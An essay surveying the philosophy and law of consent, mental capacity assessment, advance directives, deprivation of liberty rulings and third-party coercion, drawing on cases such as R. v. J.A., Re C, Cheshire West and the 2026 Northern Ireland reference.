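# Deciding whether a person has consented when acting for them against their present will

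## What consent is, and how a person's earlier and present words can conflict

Consent is a person's own permission, which releases someone else from a duty. A patient who agrees to an operation releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut her. Philosophers and lawyers discuss consent mostly in connection with medicine, sex and property, where the same physical act can be ordinary or a serious wrong depending on whether the person allowed it. A person can release others only from duties owed to that person, so I cannot give you permission to take my neighbour's car.

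When people say one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday, they have usually changed their minds, and the later answer counts. The case is harder when something has happened in between, such as an illness, an anaesthetic or a threat, that casts doubt on what they say now or stops them from saying anything. Someone still has to act, and this acting party may be a relative, a doctor, an attorney, an institution or a machine. The acting party has two things to go on. One is the person's earlier choice, meaning what they decided and expressed before the present situation arose. The other is their present wish, meaning what they say, show or do now, whether or not they are able to decide.

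### Consented to, and justified

Consent does little by itself, as Renzo (2022) shows in *Defective Normative Powers* with the example of an owner who agrees to lend a car to a friend desperate to catch a flight. The agreement removes one objection, that the friend is violating the owner's right. Taking the car may still be wrong, for instance if the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car that week. Simmons (1998) points out in *Consent* that most legal systems refuse to enforce some agreements at all, such as a person's agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill them. The reason may be that nobody can give such rights away, or that nobody can create a moral obligation to do something immoral.

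An act can also be right without consent. Renzo discusses a case by the philosopher Mollie Gerver in which a hurricane threatens the porch of a man who is abroad and can't be reached. His neighbour Katya can save it only by walking onto his land, and she reasons that he would surely want her to. Renzo thinks she may well be permitted to do this, but that calling it consensual would be a mistake. Katya would have drawn the same inference even if the owner had decided on a whim to keep everyone off his land.

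A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger in an emergency is in Katya's position, reasoning from the stranger's need and from what most people would want. That may be an excellent justification, but the stranger has not decided anything, and the justification weakens if the doctor finds a signed refusal in the stranger's wallet.

Even when an act is right, whether the person consented to it affects what the acting party owes them afterwards. *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty, 2019) gives two examples. In the first, a woman kicks a colleague under the table because he is about to fall asleep in front of his boss. She acts for his sake and in a way he would authorise, so he has no complaint. In the second, a gunman threatens to shoot a man unless he kicks a bystander, and the man complies. The bystander cannot reasonably resent the kick, but still has a claim to an apology and,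 if possible, to compensation. Emergency treatment looks more like the kick under the table.

Treating a person over their protests is less comfortable. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, imagines a woman who, while well, tells her family that if she were ever close to suicide she would want medical help, even in a hospital against her will. She then breaks down and begs them not to send her. They send her anyway, and the doctors lock her in a room. Sun holds that the family did the right thing but acted without her consent, and that their guilt afterwards is a fitting response to having done so. Guilt is weak evidence that consent was missing, since people also feel it when they have wronged nobody. But one can accept that the family acted without consent, however good their reasons, because the woman was refusing when they acted.

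### A state of mind or a communicated act

Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander defend the state-of-mind account, which holds that consent happens in the person's mind and that saying "yes" only tells the other person about it. Alexander describes consent as waiving one's right to object, or mentally accepting that another person will cross a boundary set by one's rights. The communicated-act account holds that a person hasn't consented until they convey permission, or at least try to. Some views combine the two. *Consent as an act of commitment* (Goodin 2024), for example, treats consent as an internal act followed by an outward one.

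Each side has cases that are hard for the other to explain. Renzo imagines a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father cannot reach him and does not want him to become a thief, so he silently decides to let him have the money. Renzo thinks the father does consent by deciding this, but only in a defective way, because the son was not responding to his father's decision.

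Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, challenges the view that consent is a state of mind with the example of a woman who has privately decided to let a suitor kiss her hand. Because a richer suitor is watching, she says "No, you may not", but the first man kisses her hand anyway. If her private decision was enough for consent, he has acted in a blameworthy way but has not wronged her. Manson rightly finds that hard to believe. The dispute matters less to an acting party than it seems to, because even defenders of the state-of-mind account agree that words and behaviour are normally the only evidence of consent.

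Suppose someone agreed to something at ten in the evening and is asleep at midnight. On the state-of-mind account, her consent can still stand even though she is no longer thinking about it, because Alexander, as Manson notes, treats consent as an act rather than a condition the person is in. She performed the act at ten, and on this reading her consent stands until she takes it back. The communicated-act account gives the same result, since she said yes and has not withdrawn it. Her consent lapses at midnight only on a different assumption, that consent requires a willing mind at the moment when what she agreed to is done.

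The Supreme Court of Canada adopted that assumption for sexual consent in *R. v. J.A.* A man was on trial for sexually assaulting his partner while she was unconscious, and he argued that she had agreed beforehand. The trial court convicted him, but the appeal court found no general principle against consenting in advance (quoted in Boni-Saenz, *Sexual Advance Directives*, 2016). On 27 May 2011 the Supreme Court sided with the prosecution by six votes to three, according to *No Consent to Sex when a Woman is Unconscious* (2011), a statement by LEAF, an advocacy group that had intervened in the case. The majority required "a conscious, operating mind", capable of granting or revoking consent to each sexual act (York University, *R. v. J.A.*). The dissenting judges answered that the woman had agreed while conscious and had never taken it back. Both sides claimed to be protecting her sexual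 autonomy, as ABlawg's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases* observes.

English law is less strict. According to the Public Defender Service, courts presume that a sleeping person was not consenting, but the defendant may bring evidence of consent.

It would be odd to extend the Canadian rule, that a person must be conscious to consent, to everything. Surgeons operate every day on unconscious people who agreed to it while awake, and hardly anyone thinks they operate without consent. So consent itself probably does not require being conscious. The rule looks more like a special protection for sexual contact, where the freedom to stop at any moment matters so much that the court would not let anyone give it up. The accounts of consent do not settle whether that protection is worth preventing people from agreeing in advance when they sincerely want to.

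### When consent succeeds

Manson has another trio of scenes about a hand. A man asks to kiss a woman's hand, and she nods and holds it out. In another version he has told her that he will kill her if she refuses. In yet another he is impersonating her lover. She nods and holds out her hand every time, but only in the version without threat or trickery does she give him permission. Valid consent is consent that succeeds in releasing the other person from the duty, and it has three conditions:

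- The person must have capacity, the ability to make this particular decision at this particular time.
- The person must be informed, which according to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* means knowing that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is agreeing to.
- The person must be free of disqualifying pressure, such as a threat from the one who wants the permission.

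If any of these conditions is not met, the duty remains. A woman who nods at a man threatening to kill her is complying without consenting, but an onlooker who saw only the nod could not tell the difference.

Wanting something is different from consenting to it. Renzo illustrates this with two imaginary devices. One lights up when a person desires something, such as a kiss. It would be a poor guide to consent, because people often decide against what they desire. The other lights up when the person waives their objection, and it would be a much more reliable guide. People also consent to things they don't want, such as dental work. An acting party who reports that "she wanted it" has therefore not said whether she agreed.

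Refusal and physical resistance are also distinct. A person refuses by withholding permission or taking it back, whereas resistance is bodily behaviour that may or may not express a refusal. A patient who pulls at a tube while coming round from an operation may be refusing treatment, or may only be in pain and confused. *Do you read me* draws a parallel distinction for agreement, separating a consenting state of mind from behaviour that reveals it and from the deliberate communication of consent. Resistance can still be evidence of refusal, but its absence proves very little, because a person under anaesthetic does not resist, and a person with a gun to their head often doesn't either.

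### Four cases

A woman agrees on Monday to an operation on Tuesday. When the surgeon begins, she is under anaesthetic, so her only statement is the one she made on Monday. Any doubt is about how much she agreed to, not whether she meant it. If the surgeon discovers a second problem, her agreement to the first repair does not cover it.

*Ulysses at the mast.* In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and survive, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to bind him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he begs to be released. His earlier order conflicts with his present plea, which is doubtful because he is under the song's influence. Doctors and lawyers use the term "Ulysses contract" for an arrangement in which a person asks in advance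 that others overrule their later wishes.

How much to doubt his begging depends on what the song does to him. If it drives him mad, few would say the crew must untie him. *Fickle Consent* (Dougherty 2014) describes a variant by Andy Egan with "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves the listener calm and rational but changes what he cares about, so that he would now rather stay and listen than go home to his wife and son. Dougherty thinks that the crew would be kidnapping a sane man if they kept him tied up. In a show of hands at a philosophy conference in 2013, the audience disagreed with him by 27 votes to 10. The vote doesn't settle the question, but it shows that people disagree about a change of heart with a strange cause in a way they don't about madness.

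*The woman with dementia.* A woman who is still well writes an advance directive, an instruction about what others should do if she loses capacity. She identifies with her intellect and finds the thought of life with dementia degrading, so she asks for a doctor to end her life once she can no longer decide. Some years later she has dementia. She enjoys the garden and listens to music, and when the doctor comes with a needle she pulls her arm away. (The story combines an example of Sun's with one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*.) Both the directive and the gesture are open to doubt. She may not understand what the doctor is about to do, and may simply dislike needles. But she had never lived with dementia when she wrote the directive, and she no longer has the concern that led her to write it.

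A bully tells a woman that he will smash her vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. Before the threat, she would have refused to let anyone break either one. Now she asks the bystander to smash the teapot. Her present request conflicts with her earlier refusal, and it is doubtful only because of the threat, since she is able to decide. Dougherty's essay on duress nonetheless counts the request as valid consent, because she wants the bystander to smash the teapot, given what the bully will do otherwise. He contrasts this with a case in which a bully's victim can save his glasses merely by *asking* a stranger to pinch him, whether or not the stranger does it. The victim doesn't want to be pinched, so a stranger who pinches him wrongs him.

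### The order of the questions

In each of these cases, the acting party should first ask whether the person can decide now, and then whether anyone is forcing their answer. If they can decide and nobody is forcing them, their present answer normally settles the matter, whatever they said before. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty defends this priority for refusals outside binding contracts. Whether an earlier choice still holds becomes pressing only when the person gives no present answer, can't decide, or is being forced. If there is no earlier choice, the acting party has to ask what may be done on the basis of the person's known values, or of what would be good for them.

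The case of the patient under anaesthetic is settled quickly because she cannot decide now and Monday's agreement still holds for the operation she agreed to. The case of the unconscious stranger requires working through the whole list. The woman with the teapot can decide, so the answer in her case depends on how the threat affects her request.

The cases of Ulysses and the woman with dementia are harder, because people dispute how much follows from a person's inability to decide. Sun argues that the standard for giving consent should be high and the standard for withdrawing it low. Touching someone who has not really agreed wrongs them, while holding back from someone who had agreed usually does not. If Sun is right, a person who has lost capacity can no longer validly consent, but anyone acting for them must still take their refusal into account.

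## Can the person decide now?

People usually question someone's capacity when that person refuses something, and whoever raises the question tends to think already that the person should have agreed. Lawmakers have tried to keep the assessor's opinion of the choice out of the assessment by specifying what to consider. The steps below come from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales.

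### The steps of an assessment

An assessor begins by presuming that the patient has capacity. Under the Act, anyone who wants to set her decision aside must show, on the balance of probabilities, that she lacks it. They must first have tried every practicable way of helping her decide for herself, such as finding her hearing aid or waiting for a sedative to wear off.

Next the assessor has to specify which decision is being assessed and at what time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who can no longer follow a complicated medical choice may still manage everyday ones. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, report that people who lose capacity in a manic episode often regain it in about a month, so a decision that can wait that long should probably be postponed.

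The assessor then checks whether the patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in reaching a decision, and communicate the decision. Failing any one of these is enough for incapacity, but the demands are modest. She need only retain the information long enough to decide, and she can communicate by blinking. The official notes to the Act call this a "functional" test because the assessor examines how the patient decides.

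Finally, the inability must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A woman who can't think clearly only because her husband is standing over her does not lack capacity under the Act, though something is plainly wrong with her answer.

The English case *Re C* (1994), which predates the Act, shows that a person can be seriously mentally ill and still have capacity. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon put his chance of surviving without amputation at about 15%. C refused the amputation. He also falsely believed that he had had a great career in medicine. The judge nonetheless found that C understood and believed what the doctors had told him about his foot and had made a clear choice, and forbade them to amputate without his consent. The delusion would have mattered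 if it had made him think his foot was healthy.

In the United States, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed a similar model with four abilities, which are expressing a choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Appreciation means applying the information to oneself. A patient who can recite the dangers of untreated mania, but is sure that he isn't manic, understands the information but doesn't appreciate it. The English statute doesn't list appreciation separately, so assessors have to consider it under understanding or weighing. The equivalent test in Northern Ireland includes the word "appreciate", according to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026).

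Gergel and Owen note that patients on general medical wards who lack capacity mostly have trouble with memory and thinking, whereas in mania the loss of capacity is associated with a loss of insight and appreciation. An assessor who tested only memory and logic would therefore find many manic patients capable.

### Unwise refusals

Under section 1 of the Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise. People who judge evidence well can still smoke, marry badly or skip their medication. If an unwise refusal proved incapacity, people would have the right to refuse only when the assessor agreed with them.

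A strange decision can be a good reason to assess whether someone is able to decide. If a careful man suddenly gives his house to a stranger, his family should want to know whether he understands what he has done. But before concluding that he can't make the decision, the assessor still has to find that he lacks an ability he needs to make it.

The "use or weigh" requirement is the easiest to misjudge. When a patient declines an operation after being told it would save her life, her doctor may record that she has failed to weigh the risk of death. She may have weighed it and minded it less than he does. In *CC v KK* (2012), an 82-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and dementia wanted to leave her nursing home for her own bungalow. The professionals thought she couldn't weigh the risks, but the judge, Jonathan Baker, disagreed. He thought they might have given too much weight to her physical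 safety and too little to what being at home meant to her. They also hadn't shown her in any detail what care at home would involve, so her failure to discuss it was weak evidence that she couldn't weigh it.

The assessor can check a finding of incapacity by imagining that the patient had reasoned in the same way but said yes. If the assessor would then have found her capable, the finding was based on her answer rather than her reasoning.

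### A fixed threshold or a sliding scale

People can be more or less able to make a decision, but their refusal must be either respected or overridden, so someone has to decide how much ability is enough. On the fixed-threshold view, the level required for a given decision stays the same however much harm the person's choice would do. On the sliding-scale view, the required level rises with the harm at stake. The ethicist James Drane proposed the sliding scale in 1984, and the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed it in *Deciding for Others* (1989).

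The argument for the scale starts from two mistakes an assessor could make: letting someone suffer from a choice she wasn't really able to make, or overriding someone who was able to make it. The first mistake does almost no harm when the choice is between two brands of painkiller, so a low bar is fine there, but it may kill a patient with meningitis who refuses antibiotics.

So a patient can have the capacity to accept an operation but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accept this result. Critics such as Charles Culver, Bernard Gert and Mark Wicclair think it shows that the scale measures something other than ability. Accepting and refusing the operation are options in the same choice, and someone who understands that choice well enough to say yes seems to understand it well enough to say no. The scale also favours the doctor's recommendation. Doctors recommend what they believe is the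 less dangerous option, so whenever a patient disagrees with them, they will think that she has chosen the riskier one and must meet the higher standard. An assessor could then override almost any serious refusal without admitting to disliking it.

Defenders can make the more modest claim that the stakes affect how carefully one should check for capacity, but not the standard itself. A person inspects a parachute more thoroughly than an umbrella, though both only have to open. This seems right to me, and a second opinion is worth getting before letting someone die because she refused treatment. But it doesn't justify treating the patient as incapable until she proves otherwise, which would reverse the presumption of capacity. Risky decisions are still often harder, since they may involve more information, and a patient who doesn't understand it can fail even a fixed standard.

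The idea that competence comes in degrees also appears in arguments for letting an earlier choice bind a later self, but those arguments don't depend on the sliding scale.

### How common incapacity is, and how often assessors agree

Incapacity is common in hospitals, and doctors often miss it. Vanessa Raymont and colleagues (2004) studied 302 consecutive acute admissions to medical wards, using a clinical interview and a structured interview based on Appelbaum and Grisso's model. They estimated that at least 40% of the patients lacked capacity. The clinical teams had recognised only about a quarter of the interviewed patients who lacked it. Most of the others were presumably accepting treatment, so nobody had a reason to question their capacity.

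The proportion can be much higher in particular groups. Gergel and Owen cite a study, also based on interviews and structured assessment, in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity for treatment decisions. Those people were ill enough to be admitted, so we can infer little from the figure about someone with bipolar disorder who is well.

Agreement between assessors depends heavily on whom they assess and how. Daniel Marson and colleagues (1997) showed five experienced physicians videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment on each. The physicians agreed in 98% of judgments about the healthy group but only 56% of those about the patients. Their kappa for the patients was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

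Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) found much higher agreement. Two interviewers separately assessed 55 psychiatric inpatients, between one and seven days apart, using the structured interview, and their kappa was 0.82. The structure probably explains part of the difference, but the patients also differed, and mild dementia produces many borderline cases. Neither study shows that the assessors were right, because two people can make the same mistake and there is no objective test of capacity to check them against.

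Even a good test wrongly classifies some patients as incapable. Suppose that 100 patients refuse treatment, 40 of them lack capacity, and the test is right 90% of the time in both groups. It will classify 36 of the 40 as incapable, along with 6 of the 60 who have capacity. Of the 42 patients found incapable, 6 (14%) could in fact decide.

If those 42 patients take a second, independent test that is equally accurate, it confirms on average 32.4 of the 36 correct findings of incapacity and 0.6 of the 6 mistaken ones. Overriding a refusal only when both tests indicate incapacity therefore reduces the share of wrong findings to 0.6 out of 33, or about 2%. However, about 8 of the 40 patients who lack capacity now have their refusals treated as valid, instead of 4.

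The proportion of patients who lack capacity matters as much as the test's accuracy. If only 10 of the 100 patients lacked capacity, the first test would correctly find 9 of them incapable but wrongly find 9 of the other 90 incapable too, so half of its findings of incapacity would be wrong. A test that works tolerably on an acute ward could therefore do a lot of harm if someone used it on everyone who refused a flu jab.

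The 2% is also too low, because two assessments are rarely independent. The second doctor has usually read the first doctor's notes and trained in the same place. If the patient seemed confused because she is deaf and nobody found her hearing aid, she will seem confused again. The refusal may also shock both doctors. If the second assessor confirmed every correct finding but repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 3 of 39 findings would be wrong, or about 8%. If the second assessor copied the first, the figure would stay at 14%. A second opinion is most useful when the second person hasn't seen the first result and doesn't work for the team that wants to treat the patient.

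### The objection to testing at all

In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which oversees the disability convention, distinguishes mental capacity, meaning decision-making skills, from legal capacity, which includes both holding rights and having one's decisions take legal effect (legal agency). It holds that states must not take away a person's legal agency because of a real or supposed lack of decision-making skills, so better testing of those skills would not answer its objection.

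The Committee objects that states apply functional tests in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that the tests presume someone can accurately assess the inner workings of another mind. The physicians' poor agreement about mild Alzheimer's disease gives some support to the second objection. The Committee wants states to offer people support in making decisions instead. If nobody can work out what a person wants even after significant efforts, it says others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on what they judge to be in the person's best interests.

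Many psychiatrists and lawyers reject this. In *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015), Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued that following the Committee would leave some very ill people without treatment they need, and so harm their other rights. Gergel and Owen instead distinguish the ability to make one treatment decision from a person's equal standing as a holder of rights. A person can lose and regain the ability without losing that standing. The distinction is sensible, but it answers only half of the objection. A doctor who treats a patient despite her refusal still denies that decision legal effect, even though she remains a holder of rights in general.

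I think conflicting preferences are a harder problem for the Committee to answer. Gergel and Owen describe P, a man with bipolar disorder. When well, he wants doctors to admit him as soon as an episode begins. When manic, he is sure that he is well and usually resists treatment. His wishes are clear in both states, and interpretation can't reconcile them. Anyone who follows the wishes he has when well, because he can't see what is happening to him when manic, is judging his capacity, even if they call it something else. If they follow his manic wishes instead, P may lose everything in his flat, as he did in one episode.

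### Accepting without being able to decide

If a refusal by a person without capacity matters, perhaps their agreement does too. Courts in Britain and Strasbourg have disagreed about this for two decades, mostly in cases about people living in hospitals and care homes. The European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone deprived of their liberty legal safeguards, including a speedy review by a court, but confinement with consent does not count as a deprivation of liberty.

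In 1997 a hospital informally admitted HL, an autistic man, after his behaviour deteriorated at a day centre. Staff denied him contact with his carers for three months. Because he was "compliant", the authorities maintained that he wasn't detained, according to Mental Health Law Online's *HL v UK*. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that he had been detained, because he was under constant supervision and not free to leave. The Council of Europe's *H.L. v. the United Kingdom* explains that the safeguards were missing for people who could not consent but might not resist.

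*Making Sense of Bournewood*, an early commentary named after HL's hospital, stressed the unusual facts of his case and argued against inferring from it that every compliant patient without capacity is detained. The UK Supreme Court came close to that inference in *Cheshire West* (2014), a case about three adults known as P, MIG and MEG. The majority held that a person was confined if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Their contentment made no difference, and Lady Hale wrote that a gilded cage is still a cage. People generally understood the ruling to mean that someone without capacity could never validly consent to confinement.

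Locke's example of a man in a locked room illustrates her point. The man wakes there in company he likes and stays willingly, but he isn't free to go. Applying this to social care was difficult because of the number of cases. According to Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026), applications for authorisation in England rose from 13,715 to 137,540 in a year, and then to around 300,000 a year by 2022–23, with a backlog of more than 120,000 cases.

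Northern Ireland's health minister then proposed a code of practice under which people without capacity could consent to their living arrangements by showing that they were content with them. The Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether the minister could lawfully issue it. On 2 June 2026 seven judges unanimously said yes and overruled *Cheshire West*. The judges said that someone may be able to give or withhold "valid consent" to confinement if they know, and can communicate, whether they are happy with where they live. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about the person's feelings.

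The judges' phrase has a narrower use than valid consent in the ordinary sense. It helps to determine whether the safeguards for detained people apply. *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty*, from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, warns that the phrase does not apply to consent to care and treatment. A woman who calls her care home "my place" might not count as detained there, but her smiling at a surgeon doesn't permit him to operate.

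Within those limits, the ruling has some merit. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that the judges treated coercion as a necessary part of detention and thought it arbitrary to disregard everyone's feelings because some people can't communicate theirs. A person needs much less understanding to like where she lives than to choose between care plans.

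The case of MEG makes me less confident. She lived in a small NHS home, took tranquillising medication and had outbursts, and staff sometimes physically restrained her. The judges still thought she was happy enough to count as consenting. Thirteen days later, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026), in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, listed physical restraint to manage behaviour among the possible signs of objection. It also told assessors to watch for sedation, fear of consequences and a wish not to be a burden. An assessor who followed that advice might well have disagreed with the judges about MEG.

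Oliver Lewis, a barrister for the three charities that intervened in the case, raised the same worry in the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*. He said that disabled people who don't speak may be misunderstood, and that people who depend on their carers may be afraid to complain. The problem is partly circular, because the old safeguards brought in independent assessors and a representative who could find out whether someone was really content, and now a finding of contentment can keep them from being brought in. The judges replied that wanting regular reviews was no reason to widen the definition of detention, and that people in care have other protections. Their point about the definition is fair, but the other protections have to work for people who seem perfectly happy.

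At least one judge has since asked for more than contentment. A 16-year-old known as BM lived behind locked doors with three staff watching him at all times. He regarded the place as home and came back willingly after seeing his parents. The judge ruled that BM wasn't deprived of his liberty, but added that he would not have found valid consent, because BM trusted his carers without appreciating the restrictions, Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* reports. The judge had earlier said much the same about AR, a 25-year-old man, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR*. If other judges follow him, consent to confinement will again depend on understanding, though at a lower level than capacity requires.

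The absence of an objection may be weak evidence of what a person wants. *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes the case of AB, a pregnant 17-year-old with a severe learning disability. Everyone involved agreed that a caesarean was in her best interests, but the judge refused to treat AB's response to a doctor as a preference for the operation. The judge could conclude only that AB, who had very little idea of what was coming, had not yet objected. The judge also said that if AB had strongly objected and wanted a vaginal delivery, sedating her for the surgery might well have deprived her of her liberty.

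## Is someone else forcing the answer?

A person can have full capacity and still give an answer because she is afraid of someone else. Few people doubt that a threat from the person seeking permission makes that permission invalid. But the threat often comes from a third party, such as the patient's husband. This makes the acting party's decision harder, because refusing to do what she says may leave her worse off.

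### Which threats count

Whether a threat spoils consent can depend on whether the person making it is entitled to carry it out. Dougherty's essay on duress gives two cases in which a man wants to get into the VIP area of a nightclub that is short of money. In *Boycott*, he tells the owner that he will stop coming unless she lets him in. In *Slander*, he tells her that he will spread false rumours unless she lets him in. Either would cost the club $1,000 in profit, and she gives in both times. He has her valid consent only in *Boycott*, because he is entitled to take his custom elsewhere but not to lie about her. The obvious explanation of why threats spoil consent, that people under threat don't choose voluntarily, can't account for this difference, since she is equally desperate and thinks equally clearly in both cases.

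To decide whether pressure disqualifies an answer, an acting party has to ask whether anyone had the right to apply it. Defining "voluntary" as "free of coercion" makes her choice in *Slander* involuntary, but that only repeats that he coerced her.

Consent given under a threat can be invalid even when the threatener means well. Dougherty imagines a man who knows that he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and who warns her out of concern. He isn't trying to manipulate her, but her agreement is still invalid. The threatened harm can also fall on other people. Suppose a terrorist threatens to bomb a city unless a farmer lets the terrorist pinch him. The explosion would not violate the farmer's own rights, but he can still complain that nobody should make a bombing depend on whether he lets someone pinch him.

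Dougherty builds these verdicts into what he calls the Complaint Principle. A person's consent is invalid, unless a special exception applies, when:

- she gives it only because someone is attaching a penalty to her refusal;
- she has a legitimate complaint against that person for making the penalty depend on her refusal; and
- her complaint is about how the penalty changes her incentives to refuse.

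The last condition excludes irrelevant complaints. Suppose the man in *Boycott* had promised the owner never to use his business as a customer to bargain with her. He would wrong her by breaking that promise, but her consent to let him in would still be valid.

The principle relies on a separate account of which threats are wrong, and some cases are hard to judge. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, describes a blind man with severe depression who is terrified of electroconvulsive therapy. His family will stop caring for him at home unless he has it. Losing their care might be worse for him than a beating, but Millum thinks the family may have the right to withdraw it, and that if they have that right, his agreement to the treatment counts as valid consent.

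Millum and Dougherty disagree about weak threats. Millum thinks a threat forces someone to agree only if it is strong enough to control the decision, so a robber who says "Your money or I mock you" has not forced anyone to pay. Dougherty is inclined to require only that the threat moved the person to agree. He accepts that people who plead duress as an excuse for harming others must have faced a strong threat, but sees no reason to require this of people who are giving up their own protection. He seems right, at least where the body is concerned. Suppose a patient agrees to an injection because her brother will otherwise break her phone. Perhaps she could have stood up to him, but a nurse who knows why she agreed still shouldn't inject her.

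### Authorisation, or only words

In Dougherty's *Crockery Dilemma*, a woman asks a bystander to smash her teapot so that a bully will spare her vase. In *Third-Party Acquiescence*, a man can save his glasses merely by asking a stranger to pinch him. Both cases meet all the conditions of the Complaint Principle, but the bystander may smash the teapot, while the stranger may not pinch the man. The principle therefore needs an exception that covers only *Crockery Dilemma*.

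Dougherty's exception is the Authorization Principle. A person gives valid consent if she sincerely authorises someone else to act as an extension of her own agency, in circumstances that the other person can't control. Her request is sincere if she wants the thing done, all things considered, given the options the other person has. If the woman could move the bystander's arms herself, she would have them smash the teapot. The man with the glasses would keep the stranger's hands away from him, because the bully demands only that he say the words.

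A coercer cannot use this exception to excuse himself. If his victim could control his behaviour, she would make him withdraw the threat.

An acting party can usually distinguish the cases by asking what would happen to the person if she gave permission and nobody acted on it. Suppose a woman's husband will beat her unless she gets a contraceptive implant, and her doctor can't protect her. If the husband will feel her arm for the implant, a signature alone won't protect her, and she may sincerely want the doctor to put it in. If he only wants to see a signed consent form, the doctor should let her sign it but not insert the implant.

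The doctor must also be unable to change the situation. If he could get her to a refuge that she would prefer, he can't treat the husband's threat as unavoidable and give her the injection.

### Rival accounts

Philosophers mostly argue about third-party coercion through cases of coerced sex, but the two versions of the implant case have the same structure as these. The writers below would all let the doctor insert the implant if the patient asks for it and nothing else will spare her a beating, but not if a signature would be enough to spare her. They disagree about why, and about what the doctor owes her afterwards.

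In *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2021), Mollie Gerver argues that the validity of consent depends on how the person receiving it treats the person giving it. The woman's consent is valid if she has "relative autonomy" from the doctor, meaning that he gives her every option he has a duty to give and withholds any autonomy-reducing option he has a duty to withhold. He can't stop the husband from coercing her, so he meets this standard by offering her the implant and leaving her free to refuse. If a signature alone would satisfy the husband, the doctor must also offer to let her sign without getting the implant.

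Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, ask what follows if he does offer her that option. She signs, knowing he won't insert anything. He has now given her every option he should, so her consent to the implant ought to be valid, but only as long as he never acts on it. This is like Nina telling Matt he can borrow her car on Tuesday provided he doesn't borrow it on Tuesday. Gerver denies that the woman's consent would be valid. Bajaj and Tomlin agree with her verdict but find nothing in relative autonomy to support it.

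In *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, Kiener (2021) also focuses on the recipient. He distinguishes consent "obtained by" coercion, which is invalid, from consent "merely motivated by" coercion, which is valid. A recipient obtains consent by coercion if he takes part in the threat, exploits it to get something extra, or denies the victim a way out that he could reasonably have offered. A doctor who charges the frightened woman five times the usual fee exploits the threat, so her agreement to the fee is invalid, though her agreement to the implant may be valid.

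Kiener's most useful case for hospitals involves a woman whose uncle is using a threat to force her to give a kidney to her cousin. The hospital lets surgeons declare a donor "incompatible" for almost any reason and keep the reason confidential. Her surgeon should have noticed the threat, but he never sees her alone, and she agrees to donate. Kiener counts her consent as invalid, even though the surgeon didn't know about the threat, because he failed to give her an easy way to refuse.

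Kiener himself raises the hardest case for his view. A stranger receives an envelope containing a woman's bank login and a video of her writing it down at gunpoint. She has since escaped. The stranger obviously may not log in, but he has not yet done anything wrong that could have invalidated her permission. Kiener answers that logging in would itself be the wrong that invalidates it, just as King Midas's touch made his food inedible by turning it to gold. He admits the unusual consequence that her permission is valid or indeterminate until the stranger logs in. It is hard to believe that a note written at gunpoint could ever have been valid permission. Kiener offers an alternative in which coerced consent starts out invalid and the recipient can make it valid by acting properly, but this gives up part of his focus on the recipient.

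Millum holds that threats that are both illegitimate and controlling always invalidate consent, whoever makes them, because the threatener has in effect made the victim's decision. He describes a woman whose coercer orders her to give someone $500, which the recipient innocently stores in his mattress. After escaping, she asks for it back, and clearly he should return it. This case fits Millum's view better than Kiener's, since the recipient had done nothing wrong when he took the money. Kiener could say that keeping it now would help the threat succeed. But that explains why he should return the money, not the thought that it was never his.

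Millum nevertheless lets people act on invalid consent if doing so is a reasonable joint decision, meaning one in which each person takes the other's point of view as seriously as their own. Suppose a man must sell his bike for $100 to avoid a beating, and the buyer needs a bike to get to work. The seller would prefer a gift of $100, but the buyer can't afford that and can't reasonably ask him to take the beating, so the sale is the reasonable joint decision. If the buyer could easily spare the money, he shouldn't take the bike in return.

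Kiener objects that whether the buyer wrongs the seller shouldn't depend on whether the buyer has looked after his own interests. He imagines that one person will kill a tattooist if he tattoos a certain woman, and another will beat the woman if he doesn't. She manipulates him into doing it. That is nothing like a reasonable joint decision, but she can hardly complain that he wronged her by tattooing her. Kiener also argues that a joint decision has all the essential features of valid consent, so there is little reason to call it anything else.

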